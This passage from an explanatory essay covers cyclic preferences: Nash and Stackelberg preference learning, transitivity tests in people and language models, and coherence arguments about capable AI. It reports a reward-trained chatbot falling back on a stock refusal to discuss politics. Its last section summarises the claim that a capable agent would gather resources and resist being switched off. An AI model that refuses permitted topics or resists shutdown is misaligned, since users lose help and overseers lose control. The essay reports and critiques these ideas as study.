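| Nash learning | 72% | 61% |
| Stackelberg learning, first answer | 73% | 61% |
| Stackelberg learning, improved answer | 80% | 66% |

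The improved answers had an advantage because they required a second round of generation. The judge was also the preference model that the Nash and Stackelberg methods had trained on, while the reward-trained model had maximised the average of the five attribute scores.

That average seems to explain much of the reward-trained model's poor performance. The model ended up giving a stock reply that it couldn't discuss politics. It beat the original model 85 per cent of the time on verbosity, where shorter was better, but only 32 per cent of the time on helpfulness. Adding up the scores let brevity compensate for being unhelpful. This is a failure of reward training, but it can happen even when preferences aren't cyclic.

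A larger experiment gave mixed results. Pásztor and colleagues used Stackelberg learning to train Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, and compared it with a version trained by direct preference optimisation, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model but doesn't fit a separate reward model. Both versions started from the same model and used the same prompts, but the direct preference version was also trained on answers and feedback from stronger models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, Stackelberg learning scored 35.0 per cent with first answers and 44.6 per cent with improved ones, while direct preference optimisation scored 33.4 per cent. These scores are corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. Without the correction, direct preference optimisation scored higher, at 40.2 per cent, against 25.6 per cent for Stackelberg learning's first answers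 and 34.5 per cent for its improved ones. The direct preference version was also better at following instructions that a program could check.

Stackelberg learning may be most useful when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. Suppose each of the three rankings is equally common and a user's favourite is rock. Nash learning gives rock within two tries 56 per cent of the time and within three tries 70 per cent of the time. Stackelberg learning raises these figures to 67 and 100 per cent, because each new answer is the one that beats the last. A chatbot that picked at random but never repeated itself would do equally well. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, the researchers also let every model answer five times and kept its best answer on each attribute. The Stackelberg model's average win rate over the original model rose from 74 to 77 per cent, while the Nash model's stayed at about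 72 per cent and the reward-trained model's fell from 59 to 34 per cent.

### Markov chains and image generators

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, also generate each answer from the one before. If the current answer is x, the next answer is y with probability proportional to

μ(y) × e^(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. Repeating this step many times produces a stable distribution over answers.

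If U is a difference between two scores, the Markov solution, the Nash solution and the reward-trained policy are all the same. Koriyama and Liang also examine the case where U has a small cyclic part, measured by the largest total of U around any loop of three answers. In that case, the Nash and Markov solutions both differ from the reward-trained policy by nearly the same small correction, where the reward is each answer's average U against answers from the reference model. In a simulation with 20 answers, the Nash and Markov solutions almost coincided. If cycles in real feedback are weak, handling them correctly should therefore change the chatbot only slightly.

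*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies Nash learning to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In each round, the current model produces pairs of images, a judge chooses between them, and training makes images like the winner more likely. Training also keeps the updated model close to both the previous version and the original. Hu and colleagues trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, on Pick-a-Pic, a large set of human choices, and report better alignment with human preferences than existing methods.

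The training loss in each round still has the Bradley–Terry form, because it depends on the difference between one quantity for the winner and another for the loser. Cycles can affect the result only by changing these quantities from round to round. The method also learns from newly generated images, whereas the usual direct preference method for diffusion models learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so some of the improvement could come from the new images.

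### Objections

Pásztor and colleagues point out that random answers are undesirable where consistency and reliability matter. A defender of Nash learning can reply that chatbots already sample their answers, and that the equilibrium is random only when there is no Condorcet winner. If most people recognise one answer to a factual question as the best, Nash learning will favour it.

The randomness preserves minority preferences only when there is no Condorcet winner, which limits the advantage Liu and colleagues see in it. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to every alternative, Nash learning without a penalty always gives that answer, and the other 49 per cent never get the one they prefer. Even in the symmetric cycle, each person gets their least favourite answer as often as their favourite.

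Win rates also ignore how strongly people feel. If 55 per cent of users slightly prefer a joke to a plain answer and the rest find the joke deeply offensive, the joke still wins. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that a good average can hide serious failures for some users or on some prompts. They replace the average win rate with a measure that gives more weight to bad results. Their main analysis concerns variation across opposing answers, but the method can also cover groups of annotators. They report better safety with no statistically significant loss in average win rate.

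This can protect a group that loses often, but it can't show how much each loss matters to the group. The comparisons don't record that information, so a reward model trained on them lacks it too. Strength of feeling is therefore a reason to collect richer feedback, not a reason to keep the reward model.

Another response is to model people separately. In the three-person example, each person has a consistent ranking, so a reward model that took the user's identity as an input could represent everyone's preferences exactly. This is probably the best solution when the user's identity is known and the answer affects nobody else. It doesn't work for a public default or a shared policy, where one answer has to serve everyone.

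Developers could then add up the individual scores, which would always produce a consistent ranking. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people score rock 2, 4 and 9, scissors 1, 6 and 8, and paper 3, 5 and 7. The majority preferences form a cycle, but each answer totals 15. Doubling the third person's scores leaves that person's ranking unchanged but changes the totals to 24, 23 and 22, which puts rock first. So although separate models can represent each person's preferences, combining them by adding up scores requires a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, which neither their rankings nor their utilities provide.

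The experiments also leave open whether the new methods do better because they handle cycles. Nash learning and reward training can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Suppose the chatbot must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. The highest expected reward, 0.73, comes from mixing those two answers and never giving the third. Yet people prefer the third answer to that mixture 50.5 per cent of the time. A penalty for moving away from the reference model can cause a similar disagreement. Nash learning may therefore win more comparisons simply because it trains the model to win them.

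To test whether cycles explain Nash learning's advantage over reward training, developers could split a preference model into a score part and a circular part, as Jiang and colleagues do, and run Nash learning with and without the circular part. If the advantage remained without the circular part, cycles would not be the explanation.

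## Whether observed cycles are real or noise, in people and in language models

Pooled feedback can contain a cycle even when every labeller ranks the answers consistently. One person's choices can also form a cycle when the person's preferences are not cyclic. Someone who has a consistent ranking but sometimes errs, or who changes from one consistent ranking to another, will sometimes make cyclic choices. Researchers have to rule out both error and changing rankings before concluding that a person or a language model has cyclic preferences, and no standard test rules out both.

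### How consistent choosers produce cycles

Suppose a collector ranks rock above scissors and scissors above paper, but in each choice has a probability e of taking the card she likes less. She completes the usual cycle if she gets the first two pairs right and then takes paper over rock, which has probability (1 − e)²e. She completes the opposite cycle if she gets the first two pairs wrong and the third right, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together these come to

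e(1 − e)

so someone who errs in a fifth of her choices produces a cycle 16 per cent of the time. The figure peaks at 25 per cent, for someone who chooses at random.

If she faces the same pair twice, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Errors alone should therefore produce cycles about half as often as repeated answers differ. This assumes that she errs equally often on every pair. If she never errs on the first two pairs but is close to guessing between rock and paper, her answers form a cycle nearly half the time.

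Now suppose that she never errs, but before each choice she adopts at random one of the three people's rankings from the previous section. Each choice in the cycle agrees with two of the three rankings, so she makes it two-thirds of the time. The chance that her three choices form a cycle in either direction is (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one third.

### What each test can rule out

Researchers therefore ask people to choose from each pair many times and study how often they choose each option. If p(A, B) is the probability of choosing A over B, weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least 1/2 whenever p(A, B) and p(B, C) both are. Anyone who has a single ranking and picks the higher-ranked option at least half the time in every pair meets this condition. The collector who switches between rankings violates it, even though each of her rankings is transitive.

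Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least as large as both p(A, B) and p(B, C). It holds if every option has a score and independent noise of the same kind affects each score, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A violation doesn't imply a cycle. The three-player game from earlier has a clear ranking, but it violates the condition because the first player beats the third only 55 per cent of the time, while the second beats the third 95 per cent.

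The triangle inequality is

p(A, B) + p(B, C) − p(A, C) ≤ 1

and it tests for switching. Any ranking that has A above B and B above C also has A above C. The chance of adopting a ranking with both of the first two features is at least p(A, B) + p(B, C) − 1, so p(A, C) can't be lower than that. But someone with one ranking can break the inequality by making mistakes. If she errs 5 per cent of the time on the first two pairs and 25 per cent on the third, the left side is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15.

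| Condition | What a violation rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | One ranking, with the better option chosen at least half the time in every pair | Switching between rankings |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | One set of scores with independent, identical noise | One ranking with more errors on some pairs, or switching |
| Triangle inequality | Switching between rankings without errors | One ranking with errors |

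The 70 per cent cycle from earlier sections violates all three conditions. Switching between rankings and errors together can't explain it either, if errors are equally likely in both directions and occur less than half the time. Such errors pull each percentage towards 50, so without them the percentages would have been higher than 70, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Real data are seldom this clear, and errors may be more likely in one direction than the other.

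### Experiments on people

In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 college students to compare three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Fishburn, whose theory can represent such choices, describes the first partner as very intelligent, plain and well off, the second as intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third as fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, and the other 45 had transitive ones. All 17 cycles ran in the same direction, with each student preferring whichever partner was ahead on two of the three qualities. This is reason to doubt that the cycles were random slips, but with only one pattern per student, we can't tell how many students would have given the same answers again.

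In 1969 Amos Tversky reported violations of weak stochastic transitivity among people choosing between lotteries, some with slightly larger prizes and others with slightly better chances. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) summarises the dispute that followed. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and argued that transitive preferences with noise could account for them. In 1993 Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated experiments in which Loomes and Sugden had found cycles, and concluded that a model with transitive preferences and random errors fit the new choices. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2010 and 2011 that even a clear violation of weak stochastic transitivity might come from people switching between rankings, and proposed the triangle inequality as a better test.

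One possible reason for finding few cycles is that researchers gave everyone the same lotteries, which may not have been the right ones to reveal each person's cycles. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, designed separate lotteries for each of 54 students in Rotterdam. They first used each student's choices to find six sums of money, starting at €20, that were equally far apart in value for that student. On average the next sums were about €33, €45, €60, €75 and €90. Call them steps 0 to 5. They then built sets of three bets like these, in which each state has a one-in-three chance:

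| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 4 | Step 4 | Step 2 |
| B | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 3 |
| C | Step 3 | Step 3 | Step 4 |

A is two steps ahead of B in one state and one step behind in each of the others. B compares with C in the same way, and so does C with A. If a gap of two steps counts more than twice as much as a gap of one, as regret theory usually assumes, the student should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In a separate measurement, large gaps counted disproportionately for 35 of the 50 students in that analysis.

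The predicted cycles mostly did not appear. Across 14 such tests, between 5.6 and 18.6 per cent of students chose in a cycle, and cycles in the predicted direction were no more common than cycles in the opposite direction. When students repeated a choice in this part of the experiment, they changed their answer 27 per cent of the time. By the rule above, errors alone should produce cycles about 13.5 per cent of the time, which is more than the average of about 10 per cent across the 14 tests. A model with transitive preferences and errors fitted the choices as well as one that allowed cycles. Among the ten students whose measured regret was clearly disproportionate, nobody had more than three cycles, although the theory predicted 14. This is strong evidence against regret as a common source of cycles, but the experiment didn't test other sources.

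Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found many more cycles by a different method. They adapted 11 sets of three lotteries from a mathematical paradox that resembles Gardner's dice, and asked about every pair twice, with other tasks in between. One set contained these lotteries:

- £15 with a two-thirds chance, otherwise £3
- £27 with a one-third chance, otherwise £5
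- £10 for certain

In this set, 59 per cent of people had cyclic preferences in the first round and 60 per cent in the second, and 26 per cent had the same cycle both times. The most common pattern was to prefer the first lottery to the second, the second to the certain £10, and the £10 to the first. This pattern runs in the same direction as the preference reversals described earlier, and in the opposite direction to the cycle predicted by the rule of choosing the probable winner. In the other ten sets, between 4 and 35 per cent of the patterns were cycles.

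Butler and Pogrebna calculate that random errors can produce cycles at most 25 per cent of the time, and switching between rankings at most 29.6 per cent. The second figure counts only cycles in the more common direction, and counting both directions raises it to one third. Michael Birnbaum replied in 2020 that switching and errors together could account for the choices. He has a point about the limits, since a high error rate on just one pair can raise the share of cycles to nearly a half. But the set above exceeded even that share in both rounds. It is one set out of 11, and noise could produce the rates for most of the others.

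### Using response times to separate preference from noise

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also consider how long each choice takes, which the earlier tests ignored. People generally choose faster when they have a strong preference and make more mistakes when they are nearly indifferent, so errors should tend to be slow. If a cycle comes from errors, at least one of its choices should usually be slow.

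The model starts from a two-argument utility v(A, B), which allows cycles, and adds noise. Each time a person chooses between A and B, her strength of preference s is v(A, B) plus a random amount. She chooses A if s is positive and B if it is negative, and she chooses faster the further s is from zero. The noise can be asymmetric and differ from pair to pair, but it must average zero.

The method then compares fast choices of A with fast choices of B. Suppose that, for every deadline, she chooses A within it at least as often as B. A choice of A within a given time means that s was above some positive level, and a choice of B within the same time means that s was below the corresponding negative level. So s is above each positive level at least as often as it is below the corresponding negative one, and its average can't be negative. Since the noise averages zero, that average is v(A, B),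 so she prefers A or is indifferent. If A is strictly ahead for some deadline, she strictly prefers A.

This also handles switching between rankings, which weak stochastic transitivity can't do. If the collector switches between several utility functions, her average strength of preference for A over B is the difference between A's average utility and B's. Each option has a single average utility, so her average preferences can't form a cycle.

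Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments. In the first, by Clintin Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people each made 960 choices across 20 pairs of lotteries. In the second, by Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people each made 200 choices across ten pairs while in a brain scanner. Every lottery offered a single prize or nothing.

In the second experiment, for example, participant 27 chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425 in 65 per cent of choices. They chose the $425 lottery over a 35 per cent chance of $450 in 90 per cent of choices, and the $450 lottery over the $400 one in 60 per cent. The response times confirmed all three preferences, so this counts as a genuine cycle. Participant 26 had a similar cycle over other lotteries, with 55, 80 and 60 per cent, but the response times didn't confirm the last preference, so noise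 could explain the cycle. The triangle inequality leads to the same conclusions, since only participant 27's percentages violate it.

| Average per person | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 20.56% | 15.42% |
| Share of those violations built only from fast choices | 54% | 90% |
| Possible cycles in which response times settle every preference | 20.82% | 54.25% |
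| Share of those settled cases that are cyclic | 19.24% | 13.83% |
| Share of violations of weak stochastic transitivity that noise can't explain | 19.24% | 39.58% |

"Fast" means that the person's average time for the pair was below her median for all choices. The main result, in the last row, is that about a fifth of the apparent violations survive the test in the first experiment and about two fifths in the second. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 4 and 6 per cent of all possible cycles. These are minimum figures, because in many cases the response times don't settle all the preferences, and some of those cases may also be real cycles.

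The most common patterns were chains of small trade-offs. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then returned to where they began by accepting a much worse chance at a much larger prize. Quinn's man with the electrical device similarly accepts each small step but rejects the combined result.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. The result assumes that the noise averages zero, so a steady bias, such as always misjudging one lottery's chances, counts as part of the preference. It also assumes that speed reflects only the strength of preference, which may not hold for someone who switches between a quicker and a slower way of choosing. And the theorem excludes noise in how people choose, but not chance variation in a small sample, because it treats the percentages and response times as known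 exactly. The second experiment estimates them from 20 choices per pair. Number 27's 60 per cent is 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin lands heads at least that often a quarter of the time. Even so, a defender of transitivity now has to explain why the fast choices cycle too.

### Language models and scale

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions and vary the wording. They usually describe two options, tell the model to choose one, and count its answers. Here, "the model prefers A to B" means only that it picks A more often.

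In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models (18 open and five proprietary) for cyclic preferences over 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair of outcomes in both orders, then drew outcomes three at a time and estimated the probability that the model's preferences among them formed a cycle. Random answers would give 25 per cent. The probability fell steeply as models grew, to below 1 per cent in the largest. Larger models also answered more decisively, and a single set of noisy scores predicted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

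The low rate of cycles is evidence that the model's preferences are broadly ordered, but it is weak evidence about how the model ranks similar options. Suppose a model sorted the 500 outcomes into 50 groups of ten, ranked the groups consistently, and chose at random within each group. Only about 3 in 10,000 random triples would fall inside a single group, so the test would find almost no cycles. Three outcomes of very different value are also unlikely to form a cycle.

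Cycles become more common when options are close together, at least for one of the two language models tested as judges in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025). Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 3.98 per cent of the instructions when it judged answers from three models of clearly different quality, and for 8.45 per cent when the three were about equally good. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 21 and 23 per cent whatever the models, not far below the rate for random judgments. Part of the non-transitivity came from a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Both judges are now several generations old.

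These cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues compared 20 models by their overall win rates across all the instructions, but the ranking still changed with the model used as the common opponent. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores brought the ranking closer to human judgements. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that changing the judge's instructions had helped only a little, and proposes removing non-transitive examples from the data used to train judges.

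### One noisy ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treated the remaining inconsistencies as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models, from OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters to Qwen 3.6 with 35 billion. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Every pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels.

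Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models' choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity and compared this with what a single set of noisy scores would produce by chance. For nearly every model and task, they rejected the hypothesis that a single set of noisy scores explained the choices. They still found significant violations when they kept the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

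They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each choice, the language model adopts one of the rankings at random and follows it with some noise, or picks an option at random. To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting chance patterns, they predicted choices between pairs left out of the fit. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. But a single ranking was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task, including Gemma 4 31B on every task except jokes.

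The separate rankings sometimes make sense. In human answers to the runaway-car questions, the ranking with the most weight (59 per cent) favours saving children and pregnant women, and another (26 per cent) favours saving doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking that resembles the first. On city sizes, the rankings look more like mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The model presumably has no preference about Denver's size, so a cycle in such answers is better evidence of unstable beliefs than of values.

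Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same patterns. Some of their fits were also unreliable, and in simulations the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. More importantly for cycles, they compared the mixture only with models that have one ranking. They mention that comparing options on several attributes, as May's students seem to have done, could also explain the patterns, but they didn't fit a model of that kind. Their results show that several rankings often predict better than one, but leave open whether they predict better than a two-argument utility.

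### Moral choices

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations. They gave five models pairs of short scenarios and told them to pick the worse violation. Each scenario violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning turned off. Each model judged six sets of scenarios of differing severity in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

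A language model computes a probability for every possible next word before it answers, so Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly instead of estimating percentages from repeated answers. This removes the sampling error that affects experiments on people.

| Requirement | Sets of choices that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
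| One ranking, followed at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings, without errors | 13 of 60 |

Weak stochastic transitivity, the first requirement, held in 36 of the 60 sets (60 per cent), and the other 24 contained a cycle. A set fails if even one of its 35 triples forms a cycle, so random choices among seven options would pass only about once in 400 times. GPT-5.2 did best, passing in 10 of its 12 sets.

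The last row counts against the simplest mixture account, in which a model draws a ranking and follows it exactly. It doesn't refute the account of Chawla and colleagues, whose mixture includes noise. The triangle inequality is also easy to break when a model is nearly certain of its answers. Probabilities of 99, 99 and 90 per cent break it, even though all three favour the same ranking. Each set also used only one presentation order, so a habit of favouring the first scenario would affect the result. That habit seems to matter a great deal, since reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

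When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture test. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. Averaging can hide cycles in a model's choices, as well as create cycles that no individual has when choices are pooled across people. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers across presentation orders, which could partly explain why they found so few cycles.

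### Improving an option step by step

A model with a single ranking that prefers A to B, and an improved version of A to A, should also prefer the improved version to B. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They removed sequences whose order was unclear, which left 100. They then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and counted how often a model's rate of choosing the statement stayed the same or rose with each improvement.

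| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Across all 16 configurations, the figures ranged from 10.1 per cent, for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, to 80.1 per cent. They didn't rise steadily with model size, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. They could identify the improvements but didn't consistently account for them when comparing the statement with something else.

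The test is much stricter than a search for cycles. If a model chooses one version 18 times out of 20 and the next only 17 times, it fails, although it still prefers both versions to the alternative. A cycle requires the rate to fall from above a half to below it. The test can also be too lenient, because a model passes if it gives the same answer for every version. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were nearly flat, which may have helped it get the top score. Ajayi and colleagues used exact probabilities instead of counts out of 20 for the GLM-4.5 variant that scored lowest, so even the slightest dip counted as a failure. For most models, the rates rose almost steadily overall. These results weaken the claim that large models have one precise ranking, but they don't show how often models have cyclic preferences.

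Reasoning before answering mattered more than model size within the GPT-5.4 family, though GLM-4.5 did worse when it reasoned first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also found that models from several families satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often when they reasoned first. Their overall score combines transitivity with the other three axioms, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer cycles.

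The newest models in these tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are less capable than the strongest models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The models Chawla and colleagues tested are also much smaller than frontier models. If reasoning and capability both reduce cycles, the best current models may have fewer than any tested here, but the GPT-5.4 results are a reason not to assume this.

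### Telling a mixture from a cycle

In people, most of the cycles in a typical experiment could be noise, and the cycles that regret theory predicts are rare. Some other cycles remain after accounting for noise, mainly in chains of small trade-offs and in a few carefully chosen lotteries. In the response-time data, people switching between transitive rankings could explain the remaining cycles only if response speed depends on something besides strength of preference.

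A single ranking with simple noise often describes a language model's choices poorly, even after researchers control for wording and order. But nobody has a test for models like the one based on response times, and a noisy mixture of rankings remains a serious alternative explanation to a cyclic preference. Such a mixture is plausible because models learn from text by millions of people and from feedback by many annotators.

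A model that switches among transitive rankings can produce the same choice frequencies as one with a cyclic preference. Suppose it switches equally among three rankings, which are rock > scissors > paper, scissors > paper > rock, and paper > rock > scissors. It then chooses rock over scissors, scissors over paper, and paper over rock two-thirds of the time each. The log-odds sum to about 2.08 around the loop, but they would have to sum to zero for a single score per option to fit the choices. Knowing that the model is switching doesn't solve this fitting problem, but it does matter when judging whether the model is irrational, since each ranking it adopts is transitive.

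Asking about all three pairs in one conversation, and repeating this in many new conversations, might distinguish a cyclic preference from a ranking that varies between conversations. If the model keeps one ranking throughout a conversation, cycles should be rare when the three answers come from the same conversation and common when they come from different ones. If the preference is cyclic, cycles should be common in both cases. Earlier answers might make later ones more consistent with them, so the three questions would need to be far apart or worded differently. A model whose ranking changes from one answer to the next would still look cyclic in this test.

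## Whether capable agents must have transitive preferences

Some AI researchers expect cyclic preferences to disappear as AI systems become more capable, even if the tests find them in today's language models. They argue that an agent with cyclic preferences wastes money, time or something else it values, and that a capable agent wouldn't.

### The coherence argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro seems to have been the first to apply this reasoning to advanced AI. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) argues that self-improvement leads AI systems towards the kind of agent that von Neumann described. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving its situation by its own values.

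The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls paying for trades that lead back to where you started a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is at least as good in every case and better in some. A card collector who pays a cent and ends up with the rock card she started with has followed a dominated strategy, because refusing every offer would have left her with both the card and the cent.

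Yudkowsky also applies the idea to cases without a cycle. Suppose a hospital administrator cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life but won't spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three, he could save more lives for less money by buying the machine instead. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he never thinks of one.

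The argument about AI has two premises: an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, and a sufficiently capable agent won't follow such strategies. The conclusion is that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximises expected utility. People who make this argument often add that such an agent would probably gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with most goals.

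The claim that capable agents must have transitive preferences is a prediction about behaviour, so it needs different support from the claim that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson considers preferences irrational if they would force a bad choice in some possible situation, even one that never arises. A prediction has to rest on situations that do arise, or that the system or its developers prepare for. Gustafsson also has to assume that the collector knows every offer in advance, because otherwise her losses might be due to ignorance. The prediction doesn't need this assumption, because developers have a reason to change an AI system that loses money, even if it does so through ignorance. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that even if every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is exploitable, it doesn't directly follow that an AI will be driven to become an expected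 utility maximiser.

### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky bases the first premise on a large family of "coherence theorems". The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite proves the premise.

One of them is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The card collector violates transitivity, one of its four axioms, so no utility function represents her preferences. But the theorem doesn't establish whether she will lose money, because neither its axioms nor its conclusion involves trades, losses or dominated strategies.

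The complete class theorem, named in the same discussions, does concern dominated strategies. Under the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every state of the world a positive chance. For example, suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while going without is worth 8 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Carrying the umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 3/8, and going without is best if it is below. A leaky umbrella, worth 5 in dry weather and 2 in rain, is dominated by the sound one, so it is never the best choice if there is any chance of rain.

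The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences among the results are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they must be. The example began with a number for each result, and such numbers exist only if both conditions hold. If the agent preferred rock to scissors, scissors to paper and paper to rock, we couldn't assign these numbers and the theorem wouldn't apply.

Thornley makes similar points about the other theorems. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's, while Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Thornley also finds that Omohundro overlooks completeness and continuity in his own derivation.

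Several commenters objected to the essay's title because theorems about coherent agents plainly exist. Thornley answers that, however we define "coherence theorem", either no such theorem exists or the existing ones don't support the conclusion about AI.

### Combining theorems with money pumps

A natural answer is that money-pump arguments can justify the theorems' assumptions. If a dealer can profit from any agent whose preferences are cyclic or incomplete, an agent that avoids these losses must have complete preferences without cycles. One could then use the complete class theorem to argue that the agent maximizes expected utility.

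This argument works fairly well for cycles. A dealer can profit from any agent that pays for each step around a cycle whenever someone offers it, so an agent that nobody can exploit in this way has no cycles.

Having no cycles is still weaker than transitivity, and if the agent can't compare some of its options, no utility function represents its preferences.

Money-pump arguments also don't support every axiom of expected utility theory. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds no such argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a cent to avoid a one-in-ten chance of some disaster, and also a cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent gets the reduction in risk it wants, so it hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss, though the payment may seem wasteful. An AI that puts safety absolutely above reward could therefore fail to maximise expected utility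 without being exploitable.

### A theorem without a dealer

In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a result that doesn't involve trading. At each step an agent takes an action, and its current state and action determine its next state. Only the final state has value. The agent knows the time but has no memory apart from the state.

Suppose there are three states, in which the agent holds a rock, scissors or paper card, and the agent can always swap its card for either of the others but never does. Keeping rock when it could have scissors is optimal only if rock is worth at least as much as scissors. Keeping scissors when it could have rock is optimal only if scissors is worth at least as much as rock. The same goes for the other pairs, so the agent's behaviour is optimal only if all three cards have the same value.

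Cyclic choices lead to the same result. If the agent takes rock over scissors, scissors over paper, and paper over rock at the last step, its choices are optimal only if

u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C) ≥ u(A)

and this requires all three values to be equal.

For the general proof, Wentworth and Lorell work backward, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state it can lead to. If the agent sometimes chooses one state over another and sometimes the reverse, the two must have equal value. If these equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that values every final state equally. Otherwise the final states fall into two or more groups, with no cycles between the groups. Numbering the groups in order gives values for which the policy is optimal.

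Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to answer the objection that nobody will try to money-pump an AI in real life. They argue that an agent faces choices all the time, and inconsistent choices can leave it worse off even if nobody is trying to exploit it. They add that the result extends to nearly optimal agents, for which the values must be nearly equal.

The theorem assumes that nothing happens by chance and that the agent always knows what state it is in. The proof fails if the agent is uncertain about its state. The theorem also requires that value come only at the end, because with a reward at every step, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a substantive constraint on an agent pursuing distant results, but much less of one on an agent that mainly cares about what happens along the way.

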